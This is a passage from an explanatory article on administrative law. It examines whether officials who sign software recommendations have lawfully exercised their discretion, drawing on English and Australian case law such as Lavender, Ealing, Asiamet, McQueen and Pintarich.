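# Rubber-Stamped Algorithmic Recommendations and the Fettering of Official Discretion

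## What does it mean to rubber-stamp a computer's recommendation?

In administrative law, rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without considering whether it is right for the case. The complaint predates computers. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, recalls in *AI and Public Law* a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice and so made no decision of his own. The adviser may now be software, and an official may sign hundreds of its recommendations.

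Suppose a statute says that a benefits officer may refuse a claim, and a program displays a recommendation whenever she opens one. In one eight-hour day, she sees "recommend refusal" 200 times and signs 200 refusals, which leaves at most two minutes and 24 seconds for each. Nobody has ordered her to follow the program, and nothing in the files shows whether she thought about any of the claims. This raises the question of whether she decided the claims herself or only signed the program's recommendations.

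Officials increasingly work with such software. The legal charity Public Law Project had 55 algorithmic tools used in British administrative decision-making on its register as of 2025, according to its *Public law litigation in the automated state*. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which proposes legal reforms, finds no specific framework for automated public decisions and considers basic questions about their legality unanswered, according to the technology-law society SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*. New Zealand has no overarching law on automated government decisions either, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). Courts therefore have to use principles that earlier judges developed for human decision-makers.

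### Discretion and judicial review

Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes after considering the case. Many official tasks don't involve any. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, the Canadian legal scholar McCann (2023) contrasts two of Vancouver's rules about dogs. The city issues a licence once an owner has supplied the required information and the fee, and a computer could do this without loss to anyone. But someone has to use judgment to decide whether a dog has a known propensity to attack without provocation, which would make it subject to muzzle requirements.

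The benefits officer's power is discretionary, like the power concerning dangerous dogs, because the statute provides that she *may* refuse. If it required her to refuse everyone with savings above a fixed sum, the program would have no discretion to displace, and a wrong refusal would be an ordinary mistake of fact or law.

When an official has discretion over a claim, the claimant has no right to a particular outcome. McCann describes the official's duty as one of exercising that discretion by reasoning about the case in good faith, with attention to the factors that matter. A claimant with no right to the money may still have a right to have someone with the power to pay or refuse make up their mind about the claim.

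The usual way to enforce that right is judicial review, where a court examines whether a public authority made its decision lawfully, not whether the decision was the best one. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the court to a referee, who intervenes because someone has broken a rule, not because the referee dislikes the score. So one of the 200 claimants might win even though the refusal was right on the facts, and the office might then consider the claim properly and refuse it again. Another might have a deserving claim and still lose, because the officer did think about it and reached a harsh but reasonable view.

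### The grounds that rubber-stamping can engage

A claim for judicial review relies on one or more grounds, which are recognised types of legal error. Rubber-stamping can fall under at least five grounds, though none is specific to it. They overlap enough that a lawyer for one of the 200 would probably plead several.

An official fetters a discretion by treating its outcome as already fixed by a rule, a policy or someone else's view. An authority may have a general policy, as long as its officials remain willing to make exceptions when a case calls for them. Williams notes that English courts accepted the systems that local councils used to allocate disability benefits largely because the systems were "only a starting point". An officer who treats "recommend refusal" as final is not using the recommendation as a starting point.

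An official acts under dictation when they let someone who lacks the power to decide determine the outcome. Officials may take advice, but it can go too far. The standard example is the 1970 English case of *Lavender*, in which one minister let another minister's objection settle a planning appeal. The doctrine developed around people deferring to other people, so a court would have to extend it to software or look behind the software to the managers and contractors who set it up.

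Fettering is closely related to unlawful delegation. When a statute names the person who must decide, that person cannot hand the decision over. British law does, however, allow officials to act in a minister's name under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case. Sales warns against assuming that this doctrine extends to automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a human includes a power to delegate to a machine. Someone challenging the benefits officer's refusals would argue that the program made them and she merely recorded them.

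The remaining grounds concern what the officer looked at. An official must consider every matter that the statute expressly or implicitly makes relevant. Suppose a claimant writes that she missed her appointments because she was in hospital, and the program has no field for hospital stays. If the officer signs without opening the letter, she has ignored a relevant matter, however accurate the program is in general. If the letter says only "I was ill" and nobody asks when or for how long, that may be a failure to inquire. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) lists this ground beside fettering as a possible answer to over-reliance on software. An unread letter is also something the claimant can point to as evidence, unlike the officer's state of mind.

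Sales suggests that using a system could be lawful where the human decision-maker can show that they exercised meaningful oversight and not just a token gesture, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. This suggestion comes from a judge's lecture and isn't binding, but it is a useful check. The benefits officer has the authority to change the decision. Whether she could consider all the relevant data in two minutes and 24 seconds depends on the claim. She could perhaps do so for a one-page form with one doubtful answer, but hardly for a disability claim with medical reports attached.

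### Where the official's judgment can drop out

The benefits office could have bought any of four kinds of software, and each would put the officer's judgment at risk at a different point.

**The system decides alone.** The claimant submits a form, the program refuses it and a letter goes out. A court has no official's thinking to examine, so the dispute becomes whether the authority had the legal power to decide this way at all. Sales treats that as the first question any public body should ask itself. People still make choices, but they make them in advance and for everyone at once. McCann finds these choices in deciding to use an algorithm, selecting one and designing it, the last often done by engineers who do not answer to the people it affects. Canada has used a limited version. *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, published on the law blog Administrative Law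 Matters in 2020, described a program that automatically approved eligibility in the simplest applications for some temporary visas, while a separate process dealt with admissibility and officers handled the more complex files. Approved applicants have little reason to sue, so a legal test of this arrangement is more likely to come from an automatic refusal.

**The system recommends.** The invented case is of this type. The officer has the full file and full power to decide, but she may sign without using either. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to use a system's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. But an officer without this tendency could do the same if her managers set the pace. McCann argues that when an agency demands more decisions than staff can make without the algorithm, it may lead them to decide against their own opinions or to form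 none. So it would matter a good deal whether 200 a day was the officer's own pace or a target she had been given.

**The system sorts cases into queues.** The official sees no recommendation, but she knows from the queue what sort of case to expect. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used to rate visa applications red, amber or green. Caseworkers were supposed to spend more time on red applications, and had to justify approving one to a more senior officer. Administrative Law Matters reports that about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, against 48.59% of red ones. Caseworkers could stop exercising judgment in both groups, approving green applications with little scrutiny and reading red ones looking for a reason to refuse.

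The gap between those two figures does not prove that this happened, since a tool that sorted applications accurately would produce a gap too. The stronger objection, which the tool's challengers raised, was that refusals counted as adverse events against a nationality, leading to more red ratings for that nationality and so to more refusals. If they were right, the Home Office could not use its refusal record to check the ratings, because the ratings had helped to produce that record. No court settled the point because, as Williams notes, the Home Office abandoned the tool before a judge heard the case.

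**The system summarises the file or drafts the reasons.** The official may think hard about the case, but works from a version that software has written. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense interview transcripts for caseworkers. All asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign that wants the tool suspended. In its own pilot, the Home Office had to remove 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete. In live use, the group found, Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

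The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). That answers the charge that software decides asylum claims, but it does not address the caseworker who conscientiously weighs a summary that omits the decisive fact. Johari (2026), writing on a University of London blog, contrasts search tools, which bring up the applicant's words, with generative models, which reconstruct them as new text. A caseworker can still open the transcript, but the summary is meant to save her from reading all of it.

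When the law requires an official to give reasons, they are meant partly to show how the official reached the decision. If a program writes the refusal letter, it will read much the same whether the official considered the claim carefully or never opened it.

### Fettering by rule and de facto fettering

Two benefits offices might use the same program to recommend decisions. In one, officers' discretion is fettered by rule, because a manager has told them to follow every recommendation or the software gives them no way to do otherwise. They cannot exercise their discretion, however carefully they read, because their conclusions cannot change the result.

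In the other office, the manual describes the recommendation as advice. Staff can override it, or depart from it, with one click and a sentence of explanation, but nobody has done so in three years. If this is because staff treat the recommendation as final, it is de facto fettering, which arises from how officials behave even though the rules leave them free to depart from the recommendation.

Some arrangements fall between the two. A caseworker could approve a red-rated visa application, but she had to explain the approval to a senior officer, which made approving more trouble than refusing.

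A claimant can prove fettering by rule from a document or from the design of the screen. Sales expects litigation over automated systems to depend increasingly on design papers, and training manuals to supply some of the explanation courts need. In a case of de facto fettering, the manual is the authority's best evidence. The claimant has to show how officers habitually used their discretion, which is hard to do in judicial review because it is conducted mainly on written evidence. Judges seldom allow cross-examination and do not ordinarily order the authority to disclose documents, relying instead on its duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. The benefits officer can sign a statement that she considered each claim, and the claimant's lawyer usually cannot question her about how she did so.

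The claimant cannot establish a legal wrong just by showing that the official signed all 200 recommendations, because the recommendations may have been correct. McCann gives the example of an animal shelter where an algorithm reads adoption forms and proposes approval, rejection or further review. An employee looks at what the algorithm has highlighted, checks the rest of the form for anything that points the other way, finds nothing and follows the recommendation. McCann thinks this employee has exercised discretion and used the algorithm to save time, which seems right, although the record would be identical if the employee had clicked "approve" without reading the form.

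One day of agreement proves little. Suppose that one recommendation in 100 is wrong, that the errors fall at random and that the benefits officer catches every one. In a day of 200 recommendations, she would override two on average. But the chance of a day with no errors is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, so she would sign everything on roughly one day in seven or eight. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, she would do so on about 82% of days.

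A longer record is stronger evidence. Over 20 such days, at one error in 100, the officer should have received about 40 bad recommendations, and 4,000 signatures without an override would show that she had failed to catch them. To infer this, the claimant needs to know the program's error rate, which the authority may never have measured. The claimant would still not know whether the officer read the files and missed the errors or did not read them.

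## When may an official adopt someone else's judgment?

Officials relied on other people's conclusions long before they used software, and judges have never expected them to work everything out alone. In *Delegation of Functions*, the barrister Hutchings (2016) draws on the English cases to state the rule that an authority may leave parts of its work to others, provided that it keeps the final say and exercises enough independent judgment. Hutchings concludes that the amount of independent judgment required in some contexts seems to be "not a lot".

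### Lavender and the other minister's objection

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted planning permission for mining in a reserved area. The housing minister had a policy of refusing permission in such areas if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The Minister of Agriculture objected, so the housing minister refused. Mr Justice Willis quashed the refusal because the housing minister had not himself made "the decision for which Parliament made him responsible".

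The housing minister was entitled to ask for his colleague's view and give it great weight. His mistake was to decide beforehand that this view would be decisive, so once his colleague objected, nothing the company said about its site could change the outcome. He had chosen this policy himself and could have dropped it at any time. The benefits officer is in much the same position if she or her office has decided in advance that "recommend refusal" always means refusal.

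An authority with a 100% agreement rate and a manual that calls the software advisory would cite *Blackburn*, a 1976 case that Hutchings also discusses. The Greater London Council licensed cinemas to show films that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. It had never banned one of these films, but its rules allowed it to, and the Court of Appeal thought this unused veto was enough to keep the decision in the council's hands. The case is weaker support than it looks, because the council deferred to the Board by letting films be shown, and no cinema lost anything as a result, whereas each of the benefits officer's 200 signatures denies somebody money.

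### The Ealing rating

In 2005 the English courts had to apply *Lavender* to a star rating calculated from weighted scores, a judgment much closer to a computer's output. Section 99 of the *Local Government Act 2003* required the Audit Commission, then the watchdog for English councils, to report its findings on their performance and put each council in a category.

In the 2004 round, the London borough of Ealing scored three for its services and three for its corporate assessment, which made it a "good" council on the Commission's normal matrix. But a separate inspectorate, the Commission for Social Care Inspection, had just given its social services zero stars. According to *The CPAs Achilles heel* (Cirell and Bennett, 2005), those services were performing as well as some with two stars, but were rated lower because the inspectors thought they had less capacity to improve. Cirell and Bennett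 were solicitors at the firm that acted for Ealing, so this is one side's account.

The Audit Commission had a rule that a council with no stars for social services could not rank above "weak". The rule lowered Ealing's rating by two grades, and a council's grade affected how much freedom from regulation it had. According to a local news report, *Ealing Council wins landmark case over 'weak' rating* (2005), the council's leader said that when the council contacted the Commission to discuss the rating, the Commission replied that there was "no room for discussion".

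Ealing won in the High Court that February. According to Kenny's *Audit Commission's judgement was wrong, High Court rules*, Mr Justice Walker found that the Commission had failed to "apply its own mind" to the council's performance and had treated the downgrading as "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision". Relying on *Lavender*, he reasoned that when a statute assigns a finding, a judgment or a discretionary decision to a body, that body must normally make it itself. It would therefore usually be unlawful for the body to adopt a policy of doing what another body wanted. It would also be unlawful to have a policy of changing its own conclusion whenever another body reached a particular one. This second rule would apply to a benefits office whose staff turn every approval into a refusal once a program's risk score passes some threshold.

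The Commission's chief executive, Steve Bundred, objected that the ruling could force it to second-guess other inspectorates and duplicate their work, according to Public Finance's *Judgment undermines CPA ratings* (2005). This was a fair practical worry, since Parliament had set up a specialist body to inspect social care and there was little sense in having auditors repeat its work.

On 16 May 2005 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, for reasons that Hutchings sets out. Ealing had accepted that the Commission could use the inspectorate's scores, and the judges agreed, given the inspectorate's expertise. They reasoned that the Commission could therefore also adopt the weights that turned the scores into stars, and held that it "must be taken to have been content with those weightings". The Commission had itself written the rule for the last step, from zero stars to "weak". On this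 view, it had made all the important choices in advance.

The judges distinguished *Lavender* on the ground that the inspectorate's weighting was transparent and objective, which left the Commission with sufficient oversight. The Commission could read the weights and work out the result of any set of scores, while the housing minister had agreed to accept whatever objection his colleague might raise. The court also had before it *Regina v Secretary of State for the Environment ex parte North Tyneside Borough Council* (1990), in which a minister calculating grants to councils had lawfully used the Registrar General's population estimates instead of making his own. Few people would say that the Registrar General had decided those grants, but a population estimate is one input to a calculation, whereas the zero-star rating overrode everything else the Commission had found out about Ealing.

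Ealing's solicitors criticised the ruling in *Curtain falls on Ealing review* (Cirell and Bennett, 2005). They pointed out that the Commission had never argued that it had adopted the inspectorate's weights, and that the judges did not find that it had, but only "took" it to have done so. They also complained that the rule counted the inspectorate's views again after the Commission had already counted them at earlier stages of its assessment. This second complaint seems to be more about whether the method was any good than about who decided.

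The solicitors also made a point that is harder to answer. They cited published material in which the inspectorate said its chief inspector had a final "holistic" discretion over each council's stars. If so, the rating was not just arithmetic. The chief inspector could have looked at Ealing as a whole and given it one star, and the Commission had not adopted that judgment when it adopted the weights. This would bring the case much closer to *Lavender*. According to the solicitors, the court did not address the point.

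The statute also gives Ealing's argument some support. After the Commission had reported, the Secretary of State could put its categories into an order, departing from them only to correct clerical or typographical errors. So when Parliament wanted one body to copy another's rating, it wrote that into the section, and it included no similar provision for the Commission to copy the social care inspectorate's ratings.

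Ealing did not take the case further. The challenge had cost it £350,000, according to a later local report, *Ealing gets 3 stars from Audit Commission*.

### What Ealing means for adopting a score

A benefits office could build a fairly strong argument on the appeal ruling if it used a points-based program, knew and approved the weights, and wrote its own rule about what should follow from each score. The argument is weaker if the supplier keeps the weights secret, or if the program learned them from past cases and nobody in the office can state them, because it is hard to agree with weights one has never seen. The Court of Appeal did not ask for proof that anyone at the Audit Commission had studied the weights, but it could presume agreement because the weights were available to read.

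The court also decided a narrower question than a benefits claimant would ask. It concluded that the Commission's policy "did not constitute any unlawful delegation of its decision making power", as quoted in Public Finance's *Ealing councils weak rating was lawful, Appeal Court rules* (2005). But Walker had also been troubled that the Commission applied its rule automatically and would not let the council argue that the result was unfair. An authority can write a rule itself and still fetter its discretion by refusing to consider exceptions. The Commission's task was to sort councils into categories by performance, and much of that task is treating like scores alike. A statute under which an officer *may* refuse a claim leaves more room for the claimant to argue that her case is different.

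Another difference is that an institution in *Ealing* adopted a method for all councils, while the officer who signs 200 recommendations has not adopted any method. Her managers may have adopted one. If the statute gives the power to the authority as a whole, their choice might be enough to answer a charge of delegation. It would help less if the statute requires the officer herself to be satisfied about each claim.

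### Briefs, summaries and "blind" adoption

An official who takes advice on a single case adopts a colleague's account of the facts, and often the conclusion too, rather than a method. English courts have required some engagement with such advice, but not much. Hutchings describes a 2011 case in which a council committee worked out a policy that all newly licensed taxis must be wheelchair accessible, and the council's cabinet approved it. The Court of Appeal did not expect cabinet members to consider every strand of fact and argument, but they did need to know "the main lines of relevant debate", and their papers had not given them enough information. In *Selter*, a 2005 case about a temporary traffic order, Walker quashed the order because the legal officers who approved it had dealt only with the drafting, and there was no evidence that they had thought about whether it was a good idea.

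A claimant who proves this sort of failure may still get no remedy, because courts can refuse one when a proper decision would very likely have been the same. Hutchings thinks complaints about delegation are particularly vulnerable to refusal on this ground. When nobody made a proper decision at all, as in *Selter*, an authority finds it harder to argue that the outcome would have been the same.

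The leading Australian case on departmental briefs is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A mining company had written to earlier ministers to correct an official report on how a proposed grant of land to Aboriginal people would affect the company's uranium deposit. The department's brief to a new minister left out the corrections, and he approved the grant without them. The High Court of Australia held that the decision was invalid. A minister may rely on a departmental summary without reading the whole file, and the summary may leave out trivial facts. But if it omits a material fact that the law requires the minister to consider, the minister has not considered that fact, even if he read the summary carefully.

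The Federal Court of Australia heard a claim of blind adoption in *Asiamet (No. 1) Resources Pty Ltd v Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (2003). Companies in the Consolidated Press group wanted extra time to transfer about A$126.5 million of tax losses between them. A tax official, Mr Bridge, refused on the Commissioner's behalf after reading advice from colleagues, including an internal group called the Losses Network. The companies argued that the Losses Network had really made the decision, and that Bridge had blindly adopted other people's views without giving the applications "real or genuine consideration".

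Justice Emmett rejected this. An official does not fail to consider the merits merely by taking account of recommendations from the staff responsible for giving them. Officials who make a large number of decisions may also act on facts that their advisers have found, provided they have "an accurate summary" of the relevant evidence and of the submissions the advisers have heard. The official must still exercise his own judgment, but Emmett saw no reason to infer that Bridge hadn't done so just because he had read the advice. The New South Wales Crown Solicitor has since used the passage to reason about a computerised system for collecting fines.

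In *Commissioner of Taxation v Asiamet (No.1) Resources Pty Limited* (2004), three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia endorsed the passage, but the companies still won because of a legal error in the advice. A Losses Network report had suggested that all the companies in a group should count as having one "common controller", whose presumed knowledge each of them shared. A second official drew heavily on that report in his own, and Bridge agreed with him. Justice Allsop, who gave the main judgment, accepted that a legal mistake in an internal memorandum does not always invalidate the resulting decision. But he held that the theory had no basis in law, and he treated Bridge as having applied it even though Bridge's reasons did not repeat it. He added that fairness required the tax office to warn the companies that it might use such an unusual idea, though it did not have to show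 them the reports.

Bridge also misread part of the companies' submissions. They had argued that the law was uncertain when they first transferred the losses, but Bridge took them to mean that it was currently uncertain. Allsop thought this was only a mistake of fact, which would not by itself have invalidated the decision. Citing *Peko-Wallsend*, he said he would have taken a different view if the misunderstanding had concerned something the statute required Bridge to consider.

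If courts apply these cases to software, a benefits program that ignores a merely helpful fact may cause no legal error, but if it ignores a fact the statute makes compulsory, every decision that relies on the program alone will be legally flawed. An official who follows a recommendation based on a wrong reading of the statute is likely to make the same error, as Bridge did. Allsop's point about fairness could also matter where a program gives weight to something that no claimant would think to address.

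### Is a tool like an adviser?

The New South Wales system for collecting fines is a useful comparison because it is easy to understand. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* describes one program in the system, the Debt Profile Report, as a business rule engine with no machine learning. The program checked the records of people with unpaid fines and selected the next step for each person, such as a text message or an order taking money from a bank account. Expert staff devised the rules, analysts turned them into instructions that could be coded, and programmers wrote the code.

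An authority would argue that the program's output is another form of advice. Like a brief, it condenses a file into something an official can act on, and *Asiamet* accepts that people who make many decisions need that. The program also treats people more consistently than a group of advisers would. Before Revenue NSW had a single engine, separate sets of rules could select the same person for several actions at once. Anyone with access can also read the program's rules, which isn't possible with an adviser's thinking. The appeal judges in *Ealing* put a good deal of weight on that kind of transparency.

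An official can question a human adviser, but not a program that displays only its conclusion. If an adviser's brief recommends refusal, she can ask why the medical report didn't lead to a different recommendation, and the answer may change her mind. Defenders of automated recommendations could fairly respond that busy officials seldom question their human advisers either, and that a program can list the rules that produced each recommendation. Listing the rules is a good answer for a rule engine, but a weaker one for a language model. A language model will explain its recommendation on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at its output.

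An adviser may also notice something that nobody told her to look for. The fines system did send some cases to staff, but these involved problems its designers had foreseen, such as being unable to tell whether a fine belonged to a person already on its records. The claimant who had been in hospital is in trouble because the designers of the benefits program did not foresee her situation. Human advisers, however, get tired and skim, and they miss things that a program would catch every time. That is a reason to use both, but it doesn't help the claimant if the officer treats the program's output as a complete brief.

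Officials are also responsible for the advice they give. In *Domb and Others v London Borough of Hammersmith and Fulham* (2009), a challenge to charges for disabled people's home care, the English Court of Appeal required officials who advise decision-makers to be "rigorous in both enquiring and reporting", and not simply tell decision-makers what they want to hear. A program cannot owe such a duty. The experts and analysts at Revenue NSW could answer for the rules they wrote, but they could not report on an individual debtor, because none of them had looked at one.

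The wording of *Asiamet* strains the analogy further. Emmett allowed officials to rely on an accurate summary of evidence and submissions that their advisers had *heard*, so somebody had listened to the person affected. When a program reads the fields of a database and an official signs the result, perhaps nobody has listened to that person. An authority's best answer is that some cases contain nothing to hear. If a claim consists of a one-page form and the program takes in every box, it may summarise the claim as accurately as any colleague could, and more reliably.

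An authority can also test a program on thousands of past cases, which it can't do with an adviser, to find out how often the program's summaries are wrong. But a low overall error rate does not meet Emmett's condition in a case where the summary is inaccurate. A caseworker who received one of the faulty summaries from the Home Office's asylum pilot would have had no accurate summary to rely on, however accurate the others were.

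The analogy therefore works best for claims that fit the form and worst for those where the claimant has explained something in her own words. In those cases, the benefits officer can still compensate by reading the claimant's letter before signing.

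## How much thought must an official give to a case?

An official can read a claimant's letter without absorbing what it says. Australian courts have tried for almost 40 years to define how much thought is enough, mostly in cases about migrants who had lost or failed to get visas. Their standard, genuine consideration, requires a decision-maker to engage intellectually with the merits of the case.

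### From *Khan* to an "active intellectual process"

The best-known wording of the requirement comes from *Khan v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs*, which Justice Gummow decided in December 1987. The complaint was that a minister's delegate, an official using the minister's power, had applied a policy without regard to the individual case. *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits* (Donnelly, 2018) quotes Gummow's requirement of "proper, genuine and realistic consideration to the merits of the case". Gummow added that the delegate had to be willing to set a policy aside when the circumstances called for it.

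Judges tend to use "proper", "genuine" and "realistic" as a unit, and it is hard to give each word a separate meaning. "Genuine" matters most, because it rules out consideration that is only a formality. "Proper" adds little, since consideration that breaks a legal rule is unlawful anyway. "Realistic" could mean that the official had a practical chance to take the material in, which two minutes and 24 seconds may not allow. But it could also mean that she took a sensible view of the claimant's circumstances, and a judge who reads it that way has started to assess the merits of her conclusion.

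The phrase "an active intellectual process" comes from *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). A statute for protecting Aboriginal heritage required a minister to consider a report and the representations attached to it, which were written arguments from members of the public. Chief Justice Black used the phrase to describe what considering such a document involves. Justice Burchett added that the minister could not simply rely on other people's assessment of what the representations were worth. Justice Kiefel said the minister had to know what the representations contained, apply his mind to their facts and arguments, and appreciate who was making them. He could then give them whatever weight he thought right.

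In the phrase "active intellectual process", "active" rules out an official who merely lets the pages pass in front of her, "intellectual" suggests that she must follow an argument as well as notice it, and "process" refers to how she reached the result. The phrase is clearer than the *Khan* wording, but it doesn't seem to demand more. The judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) used it to explain the *Khan* wording. They asked whether a minister had engaged in an active intellectual process, and set aside two visa cancellations because he had not had time to. The statute did not expressly require him to consider anything, but he accepted that he had to consider the merits.

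### An open mind that the official never uses

An official can meet one of Gummow's two requirements and fail the other. Suppose the benefits officer truthfully tells a court that she would override any recommendation she thought was wrong. Her mind is open, but if she never reads a claim closely enough to form a view of it, she will never think a recommendation is wrong. Now suppose her colleague reads every page of a claim, concludes that the claimant deserves the money, and refuses the claim because the program recommends refusal. He has fettered his discretion even though he thought hard about the merits.

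Claimants can also challenge de facto fettering by arguing that the officer did not give the claim genuine consideration. They then have to prove only that she did not engage with the claim, not that she treated the recommendation as final.

### The objection that judges end up deciding the merits

Courts soon extended the *Khan* phrase from cases about rigid policies to cases about how an official had treated a particular piece of evidence, where it fits less well. In *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZJSS* (2010), for example, a tribunal gave "no weight" to letters an asylum seeker had submitted that appeared to support parts of his account. According to the High Court's summary (High Court of Australia, 2010), the Federal Court quashed the decision because the tribunal had not given the letters proper, genuine and realistic consideration. The High Court unanimously reversed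 that ruling.

The tribunal had noticed the letters, since it stated what weight it gave them. If a judge calls that a failure of genuine consideration, it is hard to tell whether the judge would simply have believed the letters. The judges in *Carrascalao* later reported the High Court's warning that the phrase, taken out of context, can encourage a "slide" into reviewing the merits. They added that the High Court had not objected to its use in its original setting, where an official has applied a policy without looking at the case.

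The objection is serious because there is no natural way to measure thought. An official who spent ten minutes on a file could have spent twenty, and a judge who dislikes the result can always suppose that real thought would have produced a different one. But without some standard, an official could fulfil a duty to consider a claim just by signing a statement that she has considered it.

Judges can find it awkward to keep process and merits apart, even when they try. The *Carrascalao* judges stressed that their ruling was about process alone. Donnelly agrees with the result but finds the judgment inconsistent, because the judges found that the minister had not engaged with either case as a whole, yet rejected other complaints partly because they accepted that he had considered particular points. Some of Donnelly's examples are weaker than others, since a judge can say that a conclusion was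 reasonably open to a minister without implying that the minister thought about it. But the judges also accepted that the minister had considered whether to act without giving the two men a hearing, which is harder to reconcile with their main finding.

The main judgment in the High Court of Australia's *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022) kept the duty but stated it in plainer verbs. The plaintiff, a citizen of South Sudan, lost his humanitarian visa after receiving a 12-month prison sentence for assault. He asked the minister to revoke the cancellation, writing repeatedly that he would be killed if he returned. A delegate recorded this claim but declined to decide whether it triggered Australia's international duty not to return people to such danger, because the plaintiff could still apply for a protection visa and officials would examine the question then.

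Four judges held that a decision-maker must "read, identify, understand and evaluate" the representations, but may then give them the weight she thinks appropriate. She need not make a finding on every claim or look for claims that nobody has clearly made. But she may make a legal error if she overlooks or misunderstands relevant facts, the law or a substantial and clearly expressed argument. The judges warned that labels such as "active intellectual process" could become "a kind of general warrant" for courts to examine the merits of a decision.

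"Evaluate" is the hardest of the four verbs to satisfy for someone who signs recommendations. The benefits officer could read and fully understand a claimant's letter but still let the program determine how much weight to give it.

The evaluation can be brief, though. The delegate accepted that the man would face "hardship arising from tribal conflicts" and decided that protecting the Australian community mattered more. The majority found this sufficient, together with a rational explanation for leaving the protection question until later. Justice Edelman, dissenting, called that phrase at most "a passing euphemism" for claims of persecution, torture and death. Two years later, another delegate accepted a real chance that the man would be kidnapped and possibly killed, but refused him a protection visa because of his crimes.

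### Reading a summary instead

A court may uphold an official's decision even if the official did not read the whole file. In the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), an American citizen had asked for the return of his visa. The file held 213 pages of representations and other material. The minister chose to decide the case personally, but read only his department's 13-page submission and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. He signed the draft, which stated that he had considered the man's documents. The High Court treated this statement as inaccurate but still upheld the minister's decision.

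All seven judges agreed that a minister may rely on a summary. The five who gave the main judgment said it must be accurate and contain "a full account of the essential content". The lower court had thought that a reader might be more moved by a father's handwritten plea for his children. The High Court did not doubt this, but said it concerned how persuasive the plea was, which is a question about the merits. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones said that a difference in tone or emphasis would not be enough, and that the challenger must identify something so important that a minister who missed it could not be said to have considered the representations at all.

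AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental Advice in Ministerial Decision-Making* calls the judgment "somewhat mundane" because it largely repeats settled principles about departmental summaries. The judgment could become more significant as software takes over the summarising. An authority would argue that it makes no difference who or what wrote a summary, because the judges were concerned with what it contains. But the judges also justified letting ministers rely on summaries by citing the pressure of ministerial business and the collective expertise of a department. A caseworker whose job is to read files has a weaker claim to rely on a summary instead.

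*McQueen* does not help an officer who sees only "recommend refusal", because those words are a conclusion and do not summarise anything the claimant wrote.

### How the statute sets the effort

How much thought an official must give to a case depends on what they have to decide. Under the Australian *Migration Act*, a minister *must* cancel a visa if its holder has received a prison sentence of at least 12 months and is serving it full-time. Once an official has established those facts, there is nothing left to weigh. But the minister may later revoke the cancellation for "another reason", which the Act does not define. The official then has to consider whatever the person puts forward, such as children, illness or danger abroad.

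Some statutes list the factors an official must consider. In *Parramatta City Council v Hale* (1982), discussed in *Carrascalao*, councillors deciding a planning application had to consider the relevant factors on a statutory list. Most of the appeal judges held that the council had not considered some of them, because not every councillor had been given a reasonable chance to understand late changes to the conditions before the vote. A longer list gives the official more to consider and a claimant more chances to show that the official missed something.

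An open-ended power may call for a good deal of thought, but it has few compulsory factors for a court to check. Much of what the court can check comes instead from the claimant's own representations. According to the main judgment in *Plaintiff M1/2021*, the effort required of an official varies with the length, clarity and relevance of those representations. A benefits officer must therefore do more for a claimant who attaches a clear letter about her hospital stay than for one who only ticks boxes. An authority could reduce its officers' workload by designing a form with no space for explanation, but claimants might then complain that it had failed to inquire.

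The consequences of a decision and the lack of other safeguards can also raise the standard. The power in *Carrascalao* let a minister cancel a visa without first hearing from its holder, who then had little chance to argue for its return. The judges thought this called for particular care. But in *McQueen*, the High Court did not require the minister to read the original papers, even though the minister's choice to decide personally removed the man's right to have a tribunal reconsider the merits.

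### England and Canada

English courts address many of the same questions by asking whether the decision-maker considered the relevant matters. The English requirement that a council's cabinet know "the main lines of relevant debate" is close to the Australian rule on summaries. The judges in *McQueen* also drew on English authority to explain how a minister may use a department's knowledge.

Canadian judges look more at the reasons an official gives. Since *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada has expected those reasons to respond to the person's central arguments, and a failure to do so may suggest that the official was not alert to them. The claimant therefore does not have to prove what the official was thinking. This check is less reliable if software drafts the reasons.

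### *Pintarich* and the letter nobody had read

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office relied on its own official's failure to reach a conclusion, though citizens usually make the complaint that an official did not think.

In November 2014 the office sent Joseph Pintarich a statement showing that he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which it had discretion to do. An official named Celantano spoke to both men, then entered information into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it before he had read it. In the letter, dated 8 December, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it said included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. In May 2016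 the office cancelled only a small part of the interest, leaving him liable for the rest.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again. All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter meant payment would settle both the tax and the interest, but he lost by two to one. Celantano had meant to give him time to pay the tax while his request about the interest remained open. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest, because neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion on that request. In their view, a decision generally involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it.

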